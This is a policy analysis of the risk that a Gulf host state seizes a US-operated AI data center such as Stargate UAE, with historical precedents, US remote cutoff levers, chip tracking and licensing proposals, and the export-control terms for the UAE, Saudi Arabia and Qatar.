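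Aschenbrenner wanted these clusters in the United States or in close democratic allies, and he calculated that American natural gas could power even a 100-gigawatt one. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting an AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. But the United States stores some nuclear weapons in allied countries, under American guard and with coded locks. By that comparison, the important thing is who guards the site and holds the codes. Aschenbrenner also does not explain how a host would get a seized cluster working.

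### Four aims

A host state seizes a data center when it takes possession against the owner's will, whether or not it can cite an emergency law. The government might want to use the chips, obtain the model weights, or deny the cluster to its developer. It might also threaten any of these to win a concession. No government is known to have seized a large AI cluster, so the times below are rough estimates.

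| Aim | What the host needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the cluster to its developer | Control of the power, the cooling or the fiber | Minutes |
| Obtain the weights | A copy on the site and a way to read it | Hours if the developer was careless, otherwise perhaps never |
| Use the chips | The whole site, working software, skilled engineers and spare parts | Weeks for inference, many months for a large training run |
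| Win a concession | A threat that the developer or its government believes | As long as the negotiations last |

A host can deny the developer use of the cluster through any one layer, for example by disabling the electrical transformers, as Brookings notes. But denial alone earns the host nothing and ends the local owner's rent, so it makes sense mainly as a punishment or as a favor to one of the developer's rivals.

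A host that wants the weights has a good reason not to seize the site, because a seizure would alert the developer, which would then start locking down its systems. The host would do better to spy quietly while the model is running. Aschenbrenner says physical access makes side-channel attacks easier. These attacks recover secrets from a machine's physical behavior, such as its power use, so he warns developers not to rely on hardware encryption alone. Years of ordinary access to the building could therefore put the weights at greater risk than a sudden seizure.

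People usually assume that a host state would seize a cluster to use its chips. At Stargate UAE, the Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips already. If the Emirati government took over the site, it would gain the computing time that OpenAI had contracted for but lose OpenAI's payments, which for a gigawatt would probably be billions of dollars a year.

A threat is the easiest of the four, since the host can make it without touching the site. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a data center more than $500 million over its life cycle, or more than 5% of its total value. Shutting down a finished cluster for a year should cost more, because the chips age while they sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity requires $26 billion of servers and networks. If these stay useful for five years, an idle year wastes about $5 billion. But part of that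 loss would fall on whoever owns the chips, so an Emirati threat to close Stargate UAE would also threaten G42. The threat would also weaken as OpenAI moved its most important work elsewhere.

### From the first hour to the first year

Suppose the Emirati government decides in early 2028 to take over Stargate UAE, by then running at its full gigawatt, and use it. OpenAI and Oracle run the computers, and Emirati staff look after the power and cooling.

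In a hypothetical Emirati seizure of an OpenAI cluster, guards close the gates and order the American staff away from their screens. Engineers in the United States, who monitor the same machines, stop the jobs and revoke the site's credentials. Within an hour, OpenAI has lost the use of the cluster, partly because of its own precautions, and the Emirati government holds the locked computers.

Whether the host state gets usable model weights depends mostly on choices OpenAI made months before the seizure, and will probably be settled within the first day. Any model that was running was in the chips' memory, which empties when the machines restart or lose power. OpenAI has encrypted the stored copies and keeps the keys in the United States. If it did this properly, the host cannot read them, but if someone left a key on the site, the host may have a complete model by the end of that day.

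During the first week, the foreign staff leave or try to. The power and cooling keep working, since the people who run them are Emirati and still get paid. The government turns to G42's subsidiary Core42 to run the computers. It may also try to hire foreign experts, who would have to consider the risk of US punishment.

If the suppliers cannot disable the chips remotely, Core42 has probably abandoned the old system by the end of the first month and started again with its own software. Engineers restore inference first because they can do it a few racks at a time. If they cannot read OpenAI's weights, they can run their own model or one that anyone can download.

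A large training run would take much longer to get working, because one bad chip or cable can stop the whole job. Finding these faults is slow even with the manufacturers' help, and after a seizure they would no longer provide it. The software already on the site would keep working, but it would receive no more fixes for bugs and security holes. It seems reasonable to expect half a year of technical problems before anything like a frontier training run is possible, and Core42's engineers might never get all the chips to work as one cluster.

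A year after the seizure, broken parts have started to add up, but the cluster shrinks slowly because engineers can take parts from some machines to keep others running. Suppose Stargate UAE has lost a tenth of its chips and is down to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If the recent trend continues, the largest AI data center in the world will have grown over the same year from about 5 million H100-equivalents to about 16 million. Stargate UAE will have fallen from two fifths of the largest data center's capacity to about a ninth, far more because of new chips elsewhere than because of its own broken ones.

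Still, 1.8 million H100-equivalents is slightly more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025, and few governments have close to that much. A host that got the whole cluster working would have about as much compute as a leading developer had three years earlier. That would make it a serious AI power but would not give it the lead.

### Two battleships in 1914

States have seized complicated foreign-owned machines before, with very different results. At the start of August 1914, Britain took over two battleships that British shipyards had built for the Ottoman Empire, which had finished paying for both. Five hundred Ottoman sailors were waiting in the River Tyne to collect the larger one, and Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, gave orders to resist them by force if they tried to board. The contract allowed a takeover only if Britain was at war, and Britain had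 not yet entered the war.

The Royal Navy renamed the larger ship *Agincourt*, and it joined the main British fleet on September 7, five weeks after the seizure. The problems were small. The navy had to find a crew quickly, and took some sailors from the royal yachts and others from naval prisons. Brazil had originally ordered the ship, and some instruction plates were still in Portuguese, so sailors needed a little of the language to work many of the fittings. *Agincourt* served for the rest of the war and fired 144 heavy shells at the Battle of Jutland, though none is known to have hit.

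The seizure worked because Britain needed nothing more from the Ottomans. British companies had built the ships, and Britain already had the dockyards, ammunition and experienced sailors needed to run them. But the seizure angered ordinary Ottomans, who had donated money for the ships, and Germany won favor by giving the Ottomans two warships of its own. The Ottoman Empire entered the war on Germany's side that autumn, though there is no evidence that the seizure caused the decision.

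### Leased airliners in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its airlines were flying 515 planes leased from foreign companies. The owners demanded them back, and the European Union banned the supply of aircraft, parts, maintenance and insurance to Russia. That March, the Russian government passed a resolution that let the airlines keep the planes. Other countries seized some, and the airlines returned or bought others, which left 407, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). By 2025 the airlines had settled the owners' claims on 204 of those. The resolution was due to expire at the end of 2024, but Russia extended it to the end of 2026, and the transport ministry now wants to extend it to the end of 2028.

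In June 2025, more than three years after the ban on parts, most of the aircraft in a large London insurance case were still in Russia and still carrying passengers, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

The strain has become easier to see since then. In the summer of 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were not flying, according to HNonline's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026), which cites the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) puts that at double the normal rate. By that measure, the war and the sanctions have grounded about one plane in ten. These figures cover whole fleets, including planes the airlines own, so the rate for leased planes could be higher or lower.

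Individual airlines also differ widely from the average. The state-controlled Aeroflot Group has kept most of its planes flying, but nearly 30% of the aircraft at the other large airlines were out of service, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). Airlines with many newer Western planes have had the most trouble getting engines and parts. S7, the largest private airline, had about 32% of its fleet out of service, mostly because of engine problems on its Airbus jets. By October, Russia was asking Vietnam to lend it planes with crews and maintenance.

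The leasing companies that owned the planes have meanwhile sued their insurers to get their money back. In June 2025 the High Court in London decided six cases over 147 aircraft and 16 engines insured for more than $4.5 billion. The companies had "war risks" policies, which covered losses from things like government seizure, and "all risks" policies, which covered nearly everything else. The insurers therefore disagreed about whether the Russian airlines or the Russian government had caused the loss. According to the court's summary, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the judge found that the government had caused the loss on March 10, 2022, when it banned the planes' export, so the war risks insurers had to pay.

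AerCap, the world's largest aircraft leasing company, can recover just over $1 billion under that ruling. It had sought roughly $2 billion under its all risks cover, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026). AerCap could still lose the smaller sum, because the Court of Appeal gave several insurers permission to challenge the judgment on March 31, 2026. The issues include whether the aircraft were a "total loss" at all, according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal*, a note from another barristers' chambers.

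Under the judge's reasoning, an owner can lose a machine on the day a government forbids its removal, even if the machine is undamaged and in use. The owner of a seized cluster might be able to make the same argument. But AerCap waited more than three years for a judgment and may wait longer for a final one, and an AI developer that lost a cluster would care more about the lost time than the money.

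### Which precedent fits

Seizing a cluster in Abu Dhabi would be much more like Russia's seizure of foreign-leased airliners in 2022 than Britain's seizure of two Ottoman battleships in 1914. British shipyards had built the battleships, whereas the UAE depends on foreign companies for chips, spare parts and software. The closest AI equivalent to 1914 would be the US government keeping a shipment of Nvidia chips that a Gulf customer had already paid for.

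In one way, a seized cluster would be easier to keep running than an airline. An airliner with a worn engine part has to stay on the ground because it is unsafe to fly, while a server with a dead chip can be switched off without stopping the others. This applies more to inference, where servers can work independently, than to a training run, where one failure can interrupt the whole job.

A seized cluster would lose much of its competitive value within two or three years, even if its chips still ran perfectly, because rivals would have many more and better ones. By contrast, an Airbus from 2022 carries as many passengers as it did when new, and Russia's planes would be nearly as useful today if it could get parts for them.

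The largest difference is who operates the equipment. Russian airlines had been flying the planes for years with their own pilots and mechanics, so they could keep flying them when the government told them to stop giving them back. At Stargate UAE, if the partners' announcement is accurate, Americans operate the cluster. The Emirati government would be seizing it without the people who run it or the credentials needed to control it.

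A host with its own AI company is in a much stronger position, but how much stronger depends on what the company does. If Core42 only rents out chips elsewhere in the country, its engineers could shorten the restart from many months to perhaps a few. If it already ran the seized cluster and held the administrator accounts, the host might have almost nothing to restart. A host with no such company would have to recruit hundreds of specialists after the seizure had made it an unattractive place for them to work.

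Readable weights would help even more. Aschenbrenner worried most about China stealing the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself. He thought China could then catch up quickly, even from far behind. A Gulf host could try the same thing, and it would already have a cluster to run the model on. The model could also do some of the engineering needed to get the rest of the site working. But a sudden seizure is a poor way to get usable weights.

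### The end of the chip supply

One reply to Aschenbrenner is that a host could seize a cluster only once. The US government would then have strong reason to refuse the next export license, so the host would be trading a steady supply of chips for a single batch of aging ones. If the UAE seized Stargate UAE in 2028, it would have 1 of the 5 gigawatts that the US and UAE governments announced. It would probably give up the other 4, which would have used newer, faster chips.

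Russia's experience supports this reply. Four years after keeping the planes, it is still looking for more, and the airlines that might help are afraid to. Euronews points out that any planes from Vietnam would be Airbus or Boeing jets, so Vietnamese airlines could face secondary sanctions, penalties on outsiders who deal with a sanctioned country. A host looking for smuggled Nvidia chips could also find that potential suppliers fear sanctions.

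But Russia kept the planes anyway. The European Union had banned the sale of aircraft and parts before Russia stopped the planes from leaving, so returning them would not have restored the supply. The threat of a cutoff can restrain a host only while deliveries continue. If Washington had already stopped shipping chips to the UAE over another dispute, the Emirati government would have much less to lose by seizing the cluster.

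The reply also holds only if the host is thinking years ahead. Aschenbrenner worried about a short race, in which a lead of even a few months in AI far beyond human ability could bring a decisive military advantage. A ruler who believed that would not care much about losing chip deliveries in 2031.

A short race would also make seizure less useful. If the next six months were going to decide everything, a host that needed six months to restart the cluster would gain nothing except the damage to the developer. In a slower race, it would have time to get the chips working, but losing further chip deliveries would then matter. Only a host whose own company already ran the machines, and could read the weights stored there, could escape this problem. Aschenbrenner's fear of seizure is realistic for such a host. Other hosts could use the cluster more practically by shutting the developer out, or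 hinting that they might, than by trying to run it.

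## What the home state can cut off from a distance

The US government can act against Stargate UAE from Washington only through someone who must obey American law, fears American penalties or needs an American license. Some measures could stop the cluster the same day, while others would take years to do much damage.

### Hours, months and years

No government is known to have used these levers to shut down a large AI cluster, so the times below are estimates.

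| Lever | Effect on a running cluster | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering an American operator to suspend service and revoke credentials | Work stops | Hours |
| Ordering American staff home | The site loses people who know its systems | Days to leave, weeks to matter |
| Sanctions and frozen payments | Banks and suppliers stop dealing with the local company | Days at first, months for the full effect |
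| Ending software updates and technical support | Bugs and security holes stay open | Months |
| Stopping spare parts | Broken machines stay broken | Months to years |
| Refusing export licenses for new chips | The site cannot grow or modernize | Years |

Washington can reliably stop a cluster within hours only by ordering its operator to shut it down, and this works only if an American company holds the administrator accounts. If G42's subsidiary Core42 holds them, Washington has only slower measures, which let the cluster degrade over time.

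The United States can impose sanctions without the operator's help. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks often comply because they need access to dollars. But an Emirati power company could keep supplying an Emirati data center and take payment in dirhams.

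Losing technical support would hurt training first. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, on 16,384 Nvidia chips. At the same failure rate, a run on ten times as many chips would stop every 19 minutes. Without the manufacturers' help or replacements in stock, so many stops could make a long run impractical.

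Refusing export licenses doesn't affect chips that have already arrived, so the threat works best on a host still waiting for most of its order. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to receive up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. About 94% of the plan therefore still depended on later approvals. G42's authorization has an expiry date, and Washington could presumably withdraw the easier access to chips that it gave approved organizations in the UAE in July 2026.

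Export law may also reach installed chips. In May 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, confirmed that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China need a license wherever those companies operate. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), legitimate data center operators can keep using and servicing chips they already have "until further notice". The wording suggests that BIS thinks it could order them to stop. An American repair company would have to comply with such an order, but a local engineer in Abu Dhabi could ignore it.

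### Finding a chip

Location verification can catch smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the round trip over fiber takes three milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away.

Suppose a server in Dubai checks the location of a chip licensed only for Abu Dhabi by timing its reply to a message. If someone has smuggled the chip to Shenzhen, nearly 6,000 kilometers away, the reply will take at least 60 milliseconds. The smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal, so tampering with the timing can only make the chip look farther away.

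This method gives only a rough location. A circle of 300 kilometers around Dubai includes part of the Iranian coast, so the method needs several servers in different places. Slow networks widen the circle. A smuggler who managed to extract the secret key could answer from a computer in the right city. A chip that stays offline gives no answer, though inspectors would have reason to ask why.

In December 2025, Nvidia described chip-tracking software as optional for customers. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Faisal (2026) reported the change in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Core42 rents out chips, so the requirement may well cover it.

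The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether anyone had illegally diverted them. Commerce could choose location signals, inspections or statements from the company. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects that the bill calls the inspections only "periodic", and an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive.

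The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

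As of December 4, 2026, the bill was close to becoming law but had not passed. Since the summer, lawmakers had been trying to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, a plan that Beijing denounced in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). House and Senate leaders agreed to the plan, and on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but its leaders had not yet released the text of this one.

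If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the same deadline, Commerce will have until December 2027 to act. Stargate UAE should reach full size a month later, so most of its chips could already be in the country by then. The committee's version covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a country, so it might never apply to chips that arrived earlier and have not moved since.

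### Switching a chip off

A location check would be useless if the host seized the chips, because they would still be where they were supposed to be. To stop the host from using them, the US government would need a way to disable them. The requirement that Rehman quotes covers only detecting diversion.

A host could defeat a simple remote off switch by disconnecting the site from the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND report by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, discusses a design called offline licensing that would avoid this problem. Each chip needs a digitally signed license that covers a limited amount of work. When the license runs out, the chip stops working properly until it receives another. Disconnecting the site would not keep the chips running, because they would still use up their licenses.

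Licenses that run out could greatly reduce what a host gains from a seizure. In the hypothetical takeover of Stargate UAE, Core42 needed about a month to replace the software with its own. If each license covered 30 days of work, the chips would stop not long after Core42 got them running. A host that knew this would have much less reason to seize the site for its computing power, and Washington might approve exports it would otherwise consider too risky.

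Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Someone who stole the keys that sign the licenses could hold every chip in the scheme to ransom. With 30-day licenses, a friendly host's clusters could also shut down by accident if a war cut the Gulf's cables for six weeks and no one delivered new licenses by hand. A government that holds thousands of chips might eventually find a way around the lock.

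Customers might also buy elsewhere. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any, but Chinese companies already under pressure to buy domestic chips had another reason to do so.

Reber's argument is strongest against putting an off switch in every chip, and weaker against a licensing scheme limited to a few enormous foreign clusters, where a stolen key could do less harm. But Nvidia would then have to sell two versions of its chips, and Gulf buyers would know they were getting the restricted one.

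### Chinese customers in other countries

A chip can stay where its license allows and still do work that the US government wants to prevent. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. Chinese companies could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data center even though shipping those chips to China required a license, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley.

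A rule in force since November 19, 2026, makes this much harder. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In a January rule on sales to China, BIS (2026) put Nvidia's H200 below 21,000 units. At 21,000 units each, about 570 chips would reach the threshold, less than a thousandth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading work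 over several linked sites, because it applies to the sites' combined total.

The rule also applies to later changes of use, even by an owner who had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". So for a foreign operator with little business in the United States, the main penalty may be losing access to future chips. An operator that already had all the chips it wanted could accept that risk.

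Location checks cannot show who is renting a chip, so American officials depend on the operator for that information. Richardson and colleagues discuss having operators keep records and enforce rules for compute already abroad. Washington could demand records from Oracle much more easily than from Core42.

The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and BIS had announced that May that it would not enforce it. Even so, the repeal removes an obvious legal tool for stopping a developer from copying its best weights to a cluster abroad.

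### The prosecutor's email

The best-known test of an American cutoff in Europe involved the email of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions against the court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and the US government then sanctioned Khan. That May, citing court staff, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. His bank accounts in Britain, his home country, were also blocked.

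Microsoft denied that it had ever ceased or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the "sanctioned official". The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Khan could lose his email while the court kept its service. Microsoft's statement left unclear whether the company closed the account or the court's own administrators did so to protect everyone else's service.

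Either way, American sanctions reached Khan in the Netherlands through the companies he relied on. This is only weak evidence about clusters, because Microsoft had very little to lose by closing one mailbox, and Khan could open another the same day.

In Europe, the press account had far more influence than the denial. Officials who had worried about an American "kill switch" in general terms now had an example, and it involved a court that most European governments support. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Europe's quarrels with the United States over tariffs and Greenland that year also contributed to its new interest in "sovereign" clouds.

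In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. A lawsuit could delay such an order, but if Microsoft lost, it would have to obey.

### What a cutoff costs

Locking a site's accounts is a fast cutoff and a good response to a seizure, but using it to bargain harms a developer that still has the site. If Emirati guards have already taken over Stargate UAE, locking the accounts does OpenAI no further harm. If the US government locks them first, to win a dispute about something else, it sets OpenAI back about three weeks, as much as if the host had shut it out.

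The United States also has the least remote leverage over a host that runs the site with its own engineers, because that host can ignore American orders and keep operating without updates, as Russian airlines have done with their leased planes.

Every cutoff also gives other customers a reason to depend less on American companies. Unlike office software, a large cluster of Nvidia chips is hard to replace, so a Gulf government that saw a neighbor lose service could hardly switch suppliers in a month. But it could buy some chips from Huawei, stockpile spare parts, and insist that a local company hold the administrator accounts at its next data center. The last step would cost little if the company had the engineers, and it would remove Washington's only quick way to stop the cluster.

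## Security conditions and defense promises in the Gulf deals

The agreements behind the Gulf data centers could settle in advance who may enter a site, who may use its chips and what happens to it in a crisis, but the governments have published only parts of them. The phrase "security guarantee" can also mean either a promise by a Gulf state to keep the chips secure or a promise to defend that state.

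Security conditions are promises by a host or operator to protect chips and models from theft, diversion or use by a rival state. A defense promise is a commitment by one state to help protect another from attack. For example, the UAE would accept a security condition by agreeing to keep Chinese customers off a cluster, and the United States would make a defense promise by agreeing to help shoot down missiles aimed at it. The UAE could keep every chip away from China and still have no American promise to defend it against Iran.

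### The Emirati terms before July 2026

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials worried about G42's Chinese suppliers, especially Huawei, so the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding contract with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and to accept limits on its use of American technology.

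Despite its name, this agreement relied heavily on a private company for enforcement. The full text is not public, but Microsoft told Reuters in May of that year that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, without going through Emirati courts. Such penalties might deter G42 from renting chips to a forbidden customer for profit, but they would hardly deter the Emirati government from taking over a data center in a crisis.

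The two governments made a much larger deal in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. It included the 5-gigawatt campus and an Emirati promise to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Reuters reported that a draft would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Neither government appears to have published the text of the deal.

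The 500,000 chips were a goal, and the Commerce Department still had to license the shipments. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest, for G42 and the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain. G42's allotment was 7% of the 500,000 a year reported for the UAE and about a third of the 100,000 a year G42 had sought. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), published by the legal and policy site Just Security, estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, a tenth the size of Stargate UAE. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

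The Commerce Department made those sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish the detailed terms. It reportedly also delayed approval until it had pressed the UAE about the promised investments in the United States. Licensing was slow and frustrating for the Emiratis, but it let American officials add conditions to every shipment.

### The rule of July 10, 2026

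BIS then exempted most of the important buyers in the UAE from licensing through *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which was published in the Federal Register and took effect on July 10, 2026.

American export law sorts countries into groups. BIS took the UAE out of two groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4), and moved it into Group A:5, alongside close American allies in Europe and Asia. Countries in A:5 can receive many military and industrial goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, without a separate license for each sale.

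For the UAE, BIS limited this exception to approved recipients. Advanced AI chips still need a license unless the final recipient and every end user are approved.

| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a license for advanced AI chips? | End of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | No | None stated |
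| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review its applications favorably | Not applicable |
| Other companies | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

OpenAI, Oracle and G42 are on the list, so Nvidia can now send chips to Stargate UAE without a license. SoftBank and Anthropic are not on it. Companies can apply to BIS to join, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licenses, have no stated role.

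BIS set no limit on how many chips an approved recipient may buy and listed no rules about guards, staff, customers or administrator accounts. It expects about 50 fewer license applications a year, which would give officials about 50 fewer chances to ask for such conditions.

The approval of Emirati government agencies has received less attention than G42's but could matter more for control. It lets an agency buy Nvidia chips for its own cluster without an American company on site, and it has no end date. BIS excluded state-owned companies and government contractors from this approval, so after April 2027 the agency could not simply hand the chips to G42 to run. But if the agency hired its own engineers, the US government would have no outside operator to ask to shut the cluster down.

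### Nearly unfettered access

Just Security's analysts concluded that the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. In their view, companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that applied to earlier shipments. They also think the US government is now less able to monitor Gulf data centers and protect the model weights there.

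This is mostly right for the approved recipients, because the conditions came with licenses they no longer need. The change may also apply to chips that have already arrived, since a general provision of the export regulations releases buyers from a license's conditions once the same goods no longer require a license. G42 may therefore no longer have to follow the November 2025 requirements, unless it accepted them in a separate agreement.

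The description is too broad for the UAE as a whole. An ordinary Emirati cloud company still needs a license, and G42 may need one again in April 2027. BIS stated that approval does not override its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users. It also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to watch for diversion. The UAE's promises to the US government under the May 2025 framework may still apply, since BIS described the new rule as consistent with that framework. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much of the old protection it preserves.

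The analysts also warned in July that the UAE's limits on remote use by Chinese companies came from export licenses and so ended when the licenses did. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers with Chinese customers partly addresses this. It probably covers G42 too, because it depends on who uses the computing power, but it doesn't replace the lost conditions on physical security or reporting.

Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's Core42, disputes the criticism, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and arguing that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Easier trade could help security if it kept Emirati companies buying American chips and working with American firms that know how to guard them. But Core42 is one of the two Emirati companies that gained most from the rule, and nobody can check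 its claim against the conditions because they remain secret.

It is also unclear what Washington received in return. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on ties with China or Russia. BIS cited the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and Emirati investment in the United States. Just Security also noted that Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. It said the rule could be vulnerable if leadership in Washington changes. BIS issued the rule without a vote in Congress or public comment, and a later administration could revise it in much the same way.

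### An American G42

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for 270 days, until April 6, 2027. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the companies must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. The regulation itself does not mention their nationality, and under it the approval "shall automatically expire" on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

The difference matters because the regulation is what binds exporters. If G42 became American in March 2027 and BIS did nothing, G42's entry on the list would still expire. BIS could also extend the approval even if G42 were still Emirati. The date is therefore better understood as a chance for Washington to reconsider than as an automatic reward for changing nationality.

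BIS did not define "U.S. company". The term could mean a company that is incorporated in the US, has its headquarters there or is mostly owned by Americans. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become a US company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". Of the three, majority American ownership would require the most money, but it would not settle who would be in charge.

If American investors bought 60% of G42's shares and each share had one vote, they could choose the board. But the present owners, Sheikh Tahnoun and his partners, could keep control if their remaining 40% carried ten votes per share, an arrangement many founders of American technology companies use. For every 100 shares, the Americans would then have 60 votes and the present owners 400, or 87% of the total.

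In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. By September the company was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. G42 does not appear to have announced a completed change of nationality by early December 2026, four months before the deadline. Selling some shares would fall short of what the Emirati officials promised.

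A real change would let Washington give orders to G42 and Core42 based on their nationality. This would matter most if Core42 ended up holding the administrator accounts at Stargate UAE.

But American incorporation alone would leave engineers and passwords in Abu Dhabi. It would have much more practical effect if G42 also moved its most powerful accounts, and the people who use them, to the United States.

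If G42's approval lapses, the company will need a license to receive more chips, and so will anyone who transfers chips to it inside the UAE. The approvals of OpenAI and Oracle have no end date, so the partners could keep the project growing by having an American company buy and use the later chips. American companies would then own more of the new parts of the cluster, even if G42 stayed Emirati. G42's share of the project would also shrink, which gives it a reason to seek American investors or an extension of its approval.

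### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar did not get the same exemption as the UAE, so their deals still require licenses. Just Security predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for one, since the rule gave the UAE better terms than its rivals.

Saudi Arabia's known approval went to Humain in November 2025. That week the Saudi and US governments also signed an agreement on AI, which Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* described as a long-term economic security partnership. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) refers to an AI memorandum of understanding, probably the same document. It promises the Kingdom access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The White House did not explain how, and the fact sheet includes no chip count or rules for data centers.

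Qatar's terms are more specific. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. In the announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

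The department did not name the type of chip. If the chips are like those running at OpenAI's Abilene site in late 2025, 300,000 of them would have the computing power of about 750,000 H100s, more than a third of Stargate UAE's planned capacity. Newer chips would give Qatar considerably more computing power under the same limit.

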